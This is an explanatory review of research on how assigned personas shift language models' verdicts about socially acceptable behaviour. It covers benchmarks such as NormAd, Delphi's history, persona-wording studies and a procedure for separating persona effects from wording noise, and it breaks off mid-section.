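# How assigned personas change language models' judgments of acceptable behaviour

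## What a persona prompt does to a verdict on acceptable behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge whether someone's behaviour is socially acceptable. Their answers can change when the user adds a persona prompt, an instruction that tells the model who to be, such as a Nigerian, a Muslim, a conservative or a judge. Researchers have studied this effect mostly for nationality and American politics, and much less for religion or professional roles.

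*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) uses a short story to show that whether behaviour is socially acceptable depends on the place. Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner, and when the food arrives she starts eating with her left hand. This is fine in general but not in India, where people regard that hand as unclean. There are at least four ways to ask a model whether Sarah's behaviour was acceptable.

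| Version of the question | What the prompt adds to the story | What the addition settles |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing | Nothing; the model falls back on its defaults |
| Persona prompt | "You are a person from India." | Who the model should speak as, but not where the dinner takes place |
| Target society | "The dinner takes place in India." | Whose norms apply, with no role for the model |
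| User identity cue | "I am from India." | Something about the person asking, with no role for the model |

A verdict is the model's answer, either a label such as "acceptable" or a rating on a scale. The default verdict is the answer to the story alone, with no persona, user identity or society named. The shift is the difference between the verdict with a persona and the verdict without one. The persona often comes from the target society, but not always. For example, a prompt can ask the model to speak as a person from India about a dinner in Chicago, without specifying whether to judge it by Indian or American manners.

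A model's default verdict already has a cultural slant. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four recent models to rate 150 everyday scenarios, both without naming a society and for each of 90 named societies. In three of the models, the default answers were closest to the model's answers for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But the defaults were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. Ranking the 90 societies' surveyed norms by closeness to each model's defaults put the United States between 4th and 24th. When a persona shifts a verdict, it therefore moves it away from the model's own picture of American norms, or something near it.

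Either the operator or the user can supply a persona prompt. The operator is the business or developer that deploys the model and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally don't see. Users can type a persona prompt themselves, or reveal a cue to their identity without meaning to influence the model.

Anyone who relies on these verdicts, or audits a product that issues them, needs to know how far a persona moves the verdict, whether that movement matches real people, and who can exploit it. A match would mean that a model speaking as an Indian judges Sarah about as strictly as people in India would. An operator or user with an interest in the outcome could steer the verdict by trying several personas and keeping the one that gives the answer they want.

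### Norms and preferences

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. These shared expectations distinguish a norm from a habit or a widely held taste, and they can hold even where many people would privately prefer something else.

*Whose Norms?*, by Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, gives a case where a norm and a preference conflict. A guest at a home in Japan is expected to take off their shoes but would like to keep them on. "Is it acceptable to keep my shoes on?" is then a different question from "would you keep your shoes on?" A persona prompt can blur the two, since a model speaking as a Japanese person might report either what Japanese society expects or what that imagined person would like.

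People also have expectations about what happens after someone breaks a rule. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) call these metanorms in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, which studies who people expect to enforce a rule and how, from public shame to imprisonment. A verdict of "unacceptable" doesn't include this information, so the same word applies to a breach that draws a raised eyebrow and to one that ends a friendship.

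A norm oracle is any language model that someone asks to judge whether behaviour is socially acceptable, even if the model was not built for that purpose.

### Delphi and its critics

One early norm oracle, Delphi, did have that purpose. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations, called the Commonsense Norm Bank. On examples from the collection that Delphi had not seen, it predicted the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading general-purpose model. It also coped with small changes of context. For example, it judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong.

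Many of those queries were meant to provoke objectionable answers, and they did. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors easily drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements from the site. Delphi also judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Within days the site added a disclaimer, and soon it required users to tick three boxes before asking anything.

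Two criticisms of Delphi also apply to the chatbots that people consult today. One concerns the people whose judgments it learned from. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that the annotators who supplied Delphi's data appear to have been generally young, white and college-educated, and finds that its morality tends to mirror that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. In the example of Sarah's dinner, Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal. A persona prompt looks like an easy remedy because it asks the model to set aside its default viewpoint and adopt another.

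The other criticism, made in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), is that Jiang and colleagues conflate describing people's moral judgments with making moral judgments. They presented Delphi as descriptive, a system that predicts what people would say about an act without deciding what is right. The paper argues that even a perfectly representative collection of judgments would only support a description of what people think, and that a system using it to judge new cases is making moral judgments of its own. The objection seems sound, and personas make this confusion harder to notice. "It's wrong" from a model speaking as a Nigerian reads like a fact about what Nigerians think, though it may only be the model's guess.

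The practice continued despite both criticisms. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, write that millions of users already rely on chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions. General-purpose models now do the job that once needed a specialised system.

### How well models know American norms

Norm oracles are good at the task for at least one society, which is a better reason to use them than convenience. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (*Communications AI & Computing*, 2026), Eriksson, Karlsson, Vartanova and Strimling reported that models estimate everyday American norms more accurately than most human participants do. The same four researchers described an experiment of this kind in a 2025 preprint, and the design and figures that follow come from the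 preprint rather than the article.

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, crossed 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023 they recruited 555 Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and their average served as the norm. The prompt for the models instead asked them to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to estimate the average rating. The researchers put each scenario to each model five times and averaged the answers.

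They then treated each model as another participant and measured how much its ratings differed from the group average, in points on the ten-point scale.

| Model | Average error | Participants the model outperformed | The same, with the model's answers rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
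| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average human ratings, and GPT-5's accounted for 91%. GPT-5 was slightly better at ranking the scenarios, but its estimates were slightly further from the actual ratings.

The comparison with individuals somewhat favours the models, because they were told to predict the average rating, while a participant who rated singing on a bus was giving her own view and had no reason to aim for the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that an appropriateness rating is mostly a report of what the rater takes the shared norm to be, so people and models were estimating the same thing. That is plausible for etiquette, where few people mistake their taste for the rule, but the models still had the advantage of an explicit instruction to predict the mean. The researchers suggest a follow-up in which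 people also guess the group average. The models' high correlation with the human averages does not depend on this dispute.

The remaining errors were systematic. Americans gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, perhaps because people thought of hymnals and scripture while the model treated reading as a distraction from the service. All four models were too permissive about kissing at the movies and too strict about mumbling there. Errors were positively correlated between every pair of models, at 0.29 to 0.60, so checking one model's answer against another's will catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent. Claude Sonnet 4's answers also clustered on a few values, such as 3.25 and 7.85, so a persona could make its rating jump or leave it unchanged where another model's rating would shift gradually.

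Such success may not extend to norms that a system has to work out while acting. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested models on physical tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving, where knowing the norm helps determine which object a speaker means. Even the strongest of these models struggled to apply norms consistently, particularly when the norms were implicit, underspecified or in conflict.

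The American result is also narrow in scope. The prompt asked the model to predict Americans' average answer and assigned no persona. The result supports using a model to estimate what Americans on the whole would say about a familiar situation, but it isn't evidence of how accurate a model would be when told to answer as a particular person or asked about another society.

### Stories, forum posts and questionnaires

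Studies of personas need behaviour for the model to judge and, ideally, human judgments of the same behaviour. Three sources of material recur.

NormAd, the source of Sarah's dinner, contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Rao and colleagues took the norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource built on community interviews, and had GPT-4 Turbo write stories about them with every mention of a country removed. Each story is labelled "yes" if the character follows the norm, "no" if the character breaks it, and "neutral" if the norm does not apply to the story. In one Egyptian example, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the food. The label is "no" because the Egyptian norm is to leave a little on the plate as a sign of abundance.

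The model sees each story with the country alone, the country plus an abstract value such as respect for the host's effort, or the rule itself in plain words. These are not personas, but each fixes the norm that applies. With only the country named, the best models Rao and colleagues tested, among them GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were right 51% to 56% of the time. Those models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the way they failed is still worth checking for. Given the country alone, the five best models averaged 75% on stories whose correct answer was "yes" and 43% on those where it was "no", so a model inclined to approve could look better than it was on a set with few violations.

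NormAd's labels also have a limit that no model can fix, because they turn the Cultural Atlas's dominant account of each country into a single right answer. A model can match the label for India and still be wrong about many Indians. NormAd's labels have two faults that *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) lists as common in culture benchmarks: they equate nations with cultures and assume consensus where people disagree.

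The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole is a source of real quarrels. A member describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong, and others reply with one of five tags: the poster is in the wrong, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed. Members vote comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot attaches the top-scoring comment's tag to the post as the community's verdict (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*). In 2019, 55% of posts ended with the verdict that the other party was at fault and the poster was not.

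*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) uses the same forum but keeps the tally of judgments for each story instead of only the winning tag. It contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments. In one anecdote, the poster shut the door on a salesman after saying "Sorry, not interested", and a friend thought this rude. All seven people who judged it put the salesman in the wrong. Other stories split the forum, and recording that split matters when a model gives a probability of 0.5 that the poster is at fault. As Lourie and colleagues point out, that number could reflect either uncertainty about what people think or a confident prediction that they divide evenly. Many of the tallies are rough, though, because the median story has only eight judgments.

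The Moral Foundations Questionnaire works at a more general level. It belongs to moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues and which traces moral judgment to a small set of basic concerns. The questionnaire measures five:

- care, the concern with suffering and harm
- fairness, the concern with equal treatment, rights and cheating
- loyalty to one's group
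- authority, meaning respect for tradition and legitimate rank
- purity, also called sanctity, the concern with degradation and disgust

Respondents rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered are to their judgments of right and wrong, and how far they agree with moral statements. Each person receives a score for each of the five foundations, based on six items per foundation. Psychologists call care and fairness individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three binding foundations because they hold groups together. In American samples, liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives spread their weight more evenly over all five. Researchers can have a model fill in the questionnaire once with a liberal persona and once with a conservative one, then compare the gap between the two sets of scores with the gap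 between actual liberals and conservatives.

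## Deciding which question to ask and how to word the persona

The prompt "You are a person from India. Was Sarah's behaviour acceptable?" leaves open what the model should report. It could be the rule in India, the opinion of one Indian, or the average answer in a survey of Indians. If the user is Indian, it could also be advice. The correct answer can depend on which of these is meant, so anyone who uses a model to judge acceptable behaviour has to choose among them before choosing a persona.

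### Four questions about one dinner

| What the user wants to know | How to ask it about Sarah's dinner | Should the model's persona change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The norm in a society | "Is it socially acceptable in India to eat with the left hand at a friend's home?" | No |
| One person's judgment | "Would a 25-year-old woman from Mumbai think Sarah had behaved badly?" | Yes, where people of that description judge differently from others |
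| The average answer | "If people in India rated Sarah's behaviour from 0 to 9, what would the average be?" | No |
| Advice for the user | "I'm from India and left-handed. A friend has invited me to dinner. Which hand should I eat with?" | No, although facts about the user can |

The norm in India is the same whoever states it. If a model rates Sarah's behaviour as unacceptable in India when given an Indian persona, but acceptable in India when given a Swedish one, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. A persona might still make a correct answer more likely if it led the model to use knowledge of India that it otherwise wouldn't use.

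A persona fits the question about one person's judgment because it describes the person whose opinion the user wants. But "a person from India" is too broad. It covers more than a billion people, some of whom would take offence at Sarah using her left hand while others wouldn't notice, so almost any verdict would be right for somebody. To check the answer, the user has to describe a narrower group and find out what its members think.

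When Strimling and colleagues tested models on American norms, they asked for an average and assigned no persona. An average can differ from every individual judgment behind it. If half of a sample in India rates Sarah's behaviour 0 and the other half rates it 6, the average is 3, a rating that nobody gave. A model speaking as one of these people should answer 0 or 6, while a model estimating the survey result should answer 3. The average can also differ from the norm, because some people may rate Sarah's behaviour by their own taste rather than by what they expect of a guest.

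Advice depends on the user's situation. The user's nationality is only a weak clue to it, because someone from India may be having dinner in Delhi or Chicago, with a strict host or an old friend. The model needs this information or must state its assumptions. Telling the model to be Indian doesn't provide those details, and it doesn't indicate whether the user would accept a little disapproval to eat comfortably.

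### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

Models give very different answers when only the question changes. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) demonstrates this with stories in which someone witnesses a crime and knows, or doesn't know, the person committing it. The wrongdoer is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity, so an assault ranges from a shove in a hallway to a beating that leaves someone with fractures. After each story the prompt asks one of three things:

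- "Is it right to report it in that situation?"
- "Do people report it in that situation?"
- "Do you report it in that situation?"

The researchers gave 1,296 such prompts to six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked what was right and when asked what they would do themselves, but only about half the time when asked what people do. In one story, a man's best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it would be right to report him, but that people wouldn't, out of loyalty to a friend.

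None of these prompts contained a persona, so the choice of question alone produced a gap of about 40 percentage points. Someone who adds a persona and at the same time changes "Is it acceptable?" to "Would you accept it?" can't tell which edit changed the verdict. The size and even the direction of the gap depend on the model. In a side experiment on four versions of OLMo, a family of open models, one version answered "yes" 58% of the time when asked about what is right and 75% of the time when asked about what people do.

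It isn't clear whether the models predicted human behaviour accurately. The prompts said "people" without naming a population, so there was no particular group to check the predictions against. For 80 of the scenarios, four annotators judged whether the case *should* be reported, and the models' predictions ranked the cases in much the same order. But the annotators' task was closer to the question about what is right, so the agreement can't confirm that about half of witnesses would stay silent. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* acknowledges that it can't assess how well the predictions match real behaviour.

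"Acceptable" is ambiguous in the same way. Bicchieri defines a norm as involving both behaviour and approval, so a model could base its answer on either. A user who wants the norm can reduce the ambiguity by asking whether most people in India would disapprove of Sarah, and separately whether guests there usually avoid using their left hand.

### Whether the persona should matter once the question names the society

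In *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'* (2024), Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model's reading of a social norm should ideally stay the same whatever persona it has. Their argument, with the steps that their experiment takes for granted filled in, runs as follows:

1. The question names the society, as in "socially acceptable in India".
2. What is acceptable there depends on that society's norms and not on the gender, body size or race of whoever is judging.
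3. A norm is the same throughout its culture.
4. Replacing "a thin person" with "a fat person" in the persona prompt changes only who is judging.
5. The verdict should therefore stay the same, and any shift is an error.

The third step is false as stated. People in one country can follow different rules depending on their region, religion, class or age, so a guest who offends one household in India may not offend another. The preprint's abstract states that a norm is "universal within its cultural context". The version published two years later, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), drops that sentence and acknowledges that norms vary within a country and even within a region. It requires only that any difference between personas have a good reason, such as one persona being well-travelled and another rarely leaving home.

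However, the argument doesn't need the third step, only a question whose answer doesn't depend on who gives it. If Indians disagree about using the left hand, the correct answer is that they disagree, whether the persona is fat or thin. The argument also holds for norms that treat men and women differently. Suppose a society expects men not to offer women a handshake, and a man in a story does so. The verdict depends on his gender and is the same whether the model speaks as a man or a woman. The persona's gender matters only when the persona replaces the character, as in "I am a man, may I offer her my hand?", and then the user is asking for advice.

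The instructions that assign the persona pose more problems for the argument. One of the experiment's three templates includes the instruction that the model's responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A model that follows this instruction should do worse on Egyptian table manners when it plays someone who has never left home, because that person probably knows less about Egypt. The template changes the question from what is acceptable in Egypt to what this person would say is acceptable there. That can excuse a lower score for the persona who has never left home, but not for a fat or a physically disabled one, because neither description gives a reason to think the person knows less about etiquette.

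### Whether socially desirable personas score higher

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested the argument on four models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama. The preprint used 36 personas, and the published paper dropped "travel expert" and "globetrotter", leaving 34. Each model judged the NormAd stories with the country named, answering "yes", "no" or "neutral". It also judged short statements from EtiCor, a collection of about 36,000 etiquette norms from five world regions, answering "yes" or "no". The researchers tested every persona with three templates and averaged the percentage of correct answers.

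GPT-4o-mini got 58.0% of the NormAd stories right without a persona, 56.3% as an able-bodied person and 50.7% as a physically disabled person. The 5.6-point gap between the two personas is about 150 of the 2,600 stories, and by the argument above it should be zero. The model got 57.1% right as "a human", so being told to take on an identity explains little of the drop for the physically disabled persona.

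The paper's main finding is that models interpret norms more accurately with socially desirable personas than with less desirable ones. The following gaps are the more desirable persona's NormAd score minus the less desirable one's, in percentage points, so a positive gap fits the finding.

| Personas compared | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma 2 | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied minus physically disabled | +5.6 | +1.7 | +1.6 | −4.2 |
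| Thin minus fat | +3.2 | +3.8 | +0.7 | −4.4 |
| Attractive minus unattractive | +1.4 | +4.0 | +1.6 | −4.7 |
| Light-skinned minus dark-skinned | +1.9 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| White minus Black | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +7.8 |
| Upper-class minus lower-class | +1.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −7.2 |
| High-income minus low-income | +0.6 | −1.4 | −0.9 | +4.4 |

For GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Llama, 19 of the 21 gaps are in the direction stated in the headline, but only four are larger than two points. Mistral's gaps mostly go the other way, and it scores higher as a fat person than as a thin one. The headline fairly describes a small tendency in the first three models, where only disability, body size and attractiveness produce large gaps.

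Whether the woman or the man persona scores higher also depends on the model. On NormAd, Gemma and Llama each score about four points higher as a woman than as a man. In the paper's preprint, GPT-4o-mini does slightly better as a man (57.7% against 56.7%). In the published table, its score as a man is 56.6%, a tenth of a point below its score as a woman, although the text still describes GPT-4o-mini as the exception. Neither version's figures support a real difference for this model, and the published test finds none. On EtiCor, the preprint lists Llama's scores as 58.75% for the woman and 59.44% for the man, and the published version swaps them. The two versions also attribute the same Llama averages to different models, the preprint to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the published version to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Gaps of a point or less in these tables are therefore too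 unreliable to base conclusions on.

The significance tests don't help much in telling which persona did better. Kamruzzaman and colleagues use Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orderings agree, to test whether one persona predicts the correct labels better than another. For Mistral, tau is positive and highly significant in favour of the able-bodied persona, but that persona scored 4.2 points lower than the disabled one.

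The models' refusals are more direct evidence of stereotyping. GPT-4o-mini, answering as a physically disabled person, declined one question, saying it might not understand social norms as well as someone without a disability. Llama, answering as a man, declined another, saying it might lack the understanding of emotions and relationships traditionally associated with women. The researchers excluded such refusals from the accuracy scores, but they suspect that the same associations also make the models' other answers less accurate. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

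GPT-4o-mini did especially badly as a transgender man on stories from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Iran. The researchers suggest that this may reflect how unwelcome transgender people are there. This second explanation is harder to accept, because the model was asked whether a character in a story behaved acceptably, and the hostility the persona would meet has no bearing on that. The reported drops, such as 22 points for Saudi Arabia, also compare each country with the model's 58.0% average over all countries. Without the model's score on Saudi stories with no persona, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the persona and how much from those stories being hard.

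None of the 34 personas improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy much. The best raised it by 0.7 points on NormAd and 1.0 on EtiCor, while the worst lowered it by 7.3 points on NormAd. This is a reason to leave the persona out when the question already names the society, at least for a model that behaves like GPT-4o-mini.

### Mistral's unusable scores

Without a persona, Mistral scored 16.5% on NormAd, which has three labels, and 12.5% on EtiCor, which has two. Random guessing would score about 33% and 50%. With personas, Mistral's average rose to 30.5% and 35.6% respectively, and the engineer persona raised its NormAd score by 25 points. Because the scores without a persona are so far below chance, neither they nor the gains are a good measure of what Mistral knows about etiquette.

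Refusals are unlikely to explain the score, because the researchers removed the ones they recognised before computing accuracy. The preprint also reports very few refusals, at most 11 for any persona assigned to Mistral in NormAd. That count may be too low, since the preprint reports none from GPT-4o-mini, while the published version quotes several. But refusals could produce such a score only if the filter missed many of them and they were then counted as wrong answers.

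Mistral's low scores could come from answers in the wrong form. If it replied with a paragraph, or with a word other than the permitted labels, the scoring may have marked the reply wrong whatever its content. The EtiCor result makes this more likely. On a two-way choice, a model that always gave the same answer would score that answer's share of the labels, so scoring 12.5% with valid answers would require either very lopsided labels or a consistent habit of answering backwards. The "human" persona is evidence against a simple formatting explanation. It used the same templates as the other personas but raised Mistral's score only to 18.1% on NormAd, so the longer prompt alone didn't fix its replies.

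Neither version of the paper reports how many answers were unusable. Without the raw replies, Mistral's scores aren't evidence for or against the claim about desirable personas, and its higher score as a fat person shouldn't reassure anyone. The crime-reporting study avoids this problem by giving the share of valid answers for each model and question. Nearly all are above 99%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a valid answer only 82% of the time when asked what it would do itself. So one wording can produce many unusable answers even when the others produce almost none.

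### Names, labels and interviews

When a user wants one person's judgment, the persona prompt has to describe that person. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts in 47 earlier papers and found that they differed mainly in how they put the model in the role and how they signalled the persona's group. Combining three versions of each gives nine types of prompt.

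| | Name | Plain description | Category and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct role** | You are Ms. Hernandez | You are a Hispanic woman | You are a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female" |
| **Third person** | Think of Ms. Hernandez | Think of a Hispanic woman | Think of a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female" |
| **Interview** | An interviewee gives her name | An interviewee describes herself in plain words | An interviewee states her race and gender as categories |

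In the interview format, the prompt contains a short exchange in which the interviewee has answered questions about who she is, and the model continues in her voice. Lutz and colleagues tried all nine types on five open models, for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. For the eight combinations with human data, they also answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys.

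The researchers measured stereotyping by counting words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a White or male comparison group. "Resilience" was typical of the Black personas, for example, and "heritage" of several non-White ones. Names and the interview format each reduced the number of these words in all five models, and also narrowed the differences in that number between groups. Rephrasing a prompt without changing its type had no significant effect on those differences.

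The wording of a persona can change the language a model answers in. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B in plain words to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in a language other than English. None were when the prompt used a name to signal that the persona was Hispanic, or when it used the interview format. The interview format didn't help every model, however. Llama-3.1-8B switched language slightly more often in an interview with a plain description (12.6%) than when told directly to be a Hispanic person (8.3%).

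The benefit for survey answers was much smaller. The researchers measured the distance between a model's distribution of answers and that of real people in the same group, where 0 is a perfect match. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model, the interview format reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12, while random answers scored 0.25. Names made no visible difference, and the distance stayed at 0.14 in an interview that used a name. Two of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, gave answers that were further from people's answers than random ones were. Llama often identified the majority opinion but put almost all its probability on that answer.

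These results justify trying the interview format, but they don't show that it makes verdicts on behaviour more accurate. Lutz and colleagues worked only in English, with American categories of race and gender, and didn't test judgments of etiquette. They also measured stereotyping on the assumption that people's self-descriptions shouldn't differ merely because of race or gender. But norms differ between societies, so a wording that makes personas more alike could remove either a stereotype about Indians or a real difference between Indian and American table manners. Researchers would have to compare the personas' answers with human answers to know which it had removed.

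Names pose another problem for questions about norms because they don't identify a particular society. Ms. Hernandez could live in Mexico, Spain or Texas. Some surnames that are common among Black Americans led the models to describe French people, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. A user who wants an Indian's opinion of Sarah should therefore state the country even if the prompt also gives a name.

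### Naming the society or switching the language

An early test on GPT-3.5 gave little reason to expect that a user could elicit Indian norms by asking about Sarah in Hindi. In *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) simulated 7,286 participants from a real experiment on populist news, run in 14 European countries and Israel. They checked whether the simulated and real responses agreed on which countries were above or below average in how much the articles persuaded people and moved them to act. When the prompt didn't name the country, the responses agreed 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Naming the country in an English prompt raised agreement to 70%.

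When Kwok and colleagues kept the country in the prompt but wrote to each simulated participant in their native language, agreement fell back to a level they couldn't distinguish from chance. The same happened when they assigned the languages to countries at random. They concluded that the prompting language does affect the responses, but not in the correct way.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025), a much larger study of newer models, reached a similar conclusion. It put 63 questions from two international values surveys to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective, and collected 332,640 responses. Native speakers corrected the translations. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but the instruction brought them closer to those of people in the country concerned. Combining the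 instruction with the local language worked no better than giving it in English.

Even with the explicit instruction, all ten models, wherever their developers were based, kept leaning towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. The models were answering questions about values rather than judging a particular dinner, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté acknowledge that the survey's country averages can't represent everyone in a country. Still, the result favours naming India in an English prompt over translating the prompt into Hindi and leaving India out.

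Language can also affect a verdict when no culture is at issue. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that models' moral judgments shift with the language of the prompt, in patterns that only partly match those of people. Suppose an auditor asks about Sarah in English without a persona and in Hindi with an Indian one, and the verdict changes from acceptable to unacceptable. Either the persona or the translation may have caused the change, and asking in Hindi without the persona would show which.

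## Measuring how far the verdict moves

An auditor who finds that a persona changed the verdict on Sarah's dinner still has to rule out two duller explanations. The model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, or it may be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than to the identity it describes. This procedure separates the three:

1. Ask for the default verdict. If the question has to name a society, name it in every version, so that the persona is the only difference.
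2. Send exactly the same prompt again, ten times or more. The spread of the answers is the model's repeat noise.
3. Reword the prompt in several ways that keep its meaning, and average the repeats for each wording. The spread between these averages is the wording effect.
4. Add the persona to each wording and change nothing else.
5. Repeat each of these prompts too, and reword the persona itself, for example from "You are a person from India" to "Answer as someone from India would".
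6. For each wording, subtract the verdict without the persona from the verdict with it. Compare the average of these shifts with the wording effect.

Here is an invented example. A model rates Sarah's behaviour from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), and each number is an average over repeats.

| | Without the persona | With the persona | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
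| Wording B | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Wording C | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The mean shift is −0.3, but wording alone moves the persona's answer by 0.4, from 2.4 to 2.8. The auditor can't report 0.3 as a fixed effect of the persona, because another wording might give a different figure. The direction looks steadier, since the rating falls under all three wordings. But if the persona had no effect and each difference were equally likely to go up or down, all three would still agree in direction a quarter of the time. With six wordings, that would happen about 3% of the time.

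The example also shows why the wording has to be the same with and without the persona. Comparing wording A without the persona to wording C with it gives a shift of zero, but comparing wording C without the persona to wording A with it gives a shift of −0.6.

When the verdict is a label, the same procedure works with percentages. If the model answers "unacceptable" in four runs out of ten without the persona and in seven with it, the shift is 30 percentage points.

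### How much verdicts move without a persona

Models' verdicts vary enough between repeated runs and between wordings to matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this variation on everyday quarrels in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models, without personas, who was at fault in 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They then had another model edit the posts while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or added one. Larger edits retold the story from another point of view and dropped the forum's jargon. On a sample of 100 posts, they also left the story unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

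| How often the verdict changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs of the same prompt didn't all agree | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Small edits to the story | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| New point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |

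GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions moved from the user's message to the system prompt. Consistent verdicts on a repeated prompt therefore don't show that a model will give the same verdicts when the prompt varies. This matters especially for personas, because developers usually put them in the system prompt. An auditor who moves the instructions there along with the persona may mistake the effect of the move for the effect of the persona. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the instructions in one place and giving the model a neutral system prompt when there is no persona.

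Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits change verdicts about as often as chance does. Their comparison slightly favours that conclusion, because three runs can disagree with each other in more ways than one edited post can differ from the majority verdict. Small edits probably do have some effect beyond chance on GPT-4.1's verdicts. Verdicts blaming nobody or everybody changed most easily, while verdicts against the other party were the most stable. An auditor who tests only clear-cut stories will underestimate both the effect of wording and any effect the persona adds.

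Studies that reworded the persona itself used related tasks. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice that models write in a user's language with advice they write for a persona who speaks it. Across three wordings of the persona, 14 of 17 measured features kept differing in the same direction, but the size of the differences changed. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) measures how well simulated participants reproduce the findings of behavioural experiments. It compares three wordings of one demographic persona with four different designs for the simulated participant. In four tests (two models on two experiments each), rewording moved the score between 16% and 75% as far as changing the design did. Neither study measured how wording affects verdicts on manners, but both suggest that the direction of a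 shift is easier to establish than its size.

### The moral susceptibility benchmark

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) separately measures how much 15 models' answers vary when a question is repeated and how much they vary between personas. Each model role-played 100 characters from an existing collection of descriptions made for generating synthetic data. As each character, it answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered every item ten times per character, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

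They calculated two quantities from the answers:

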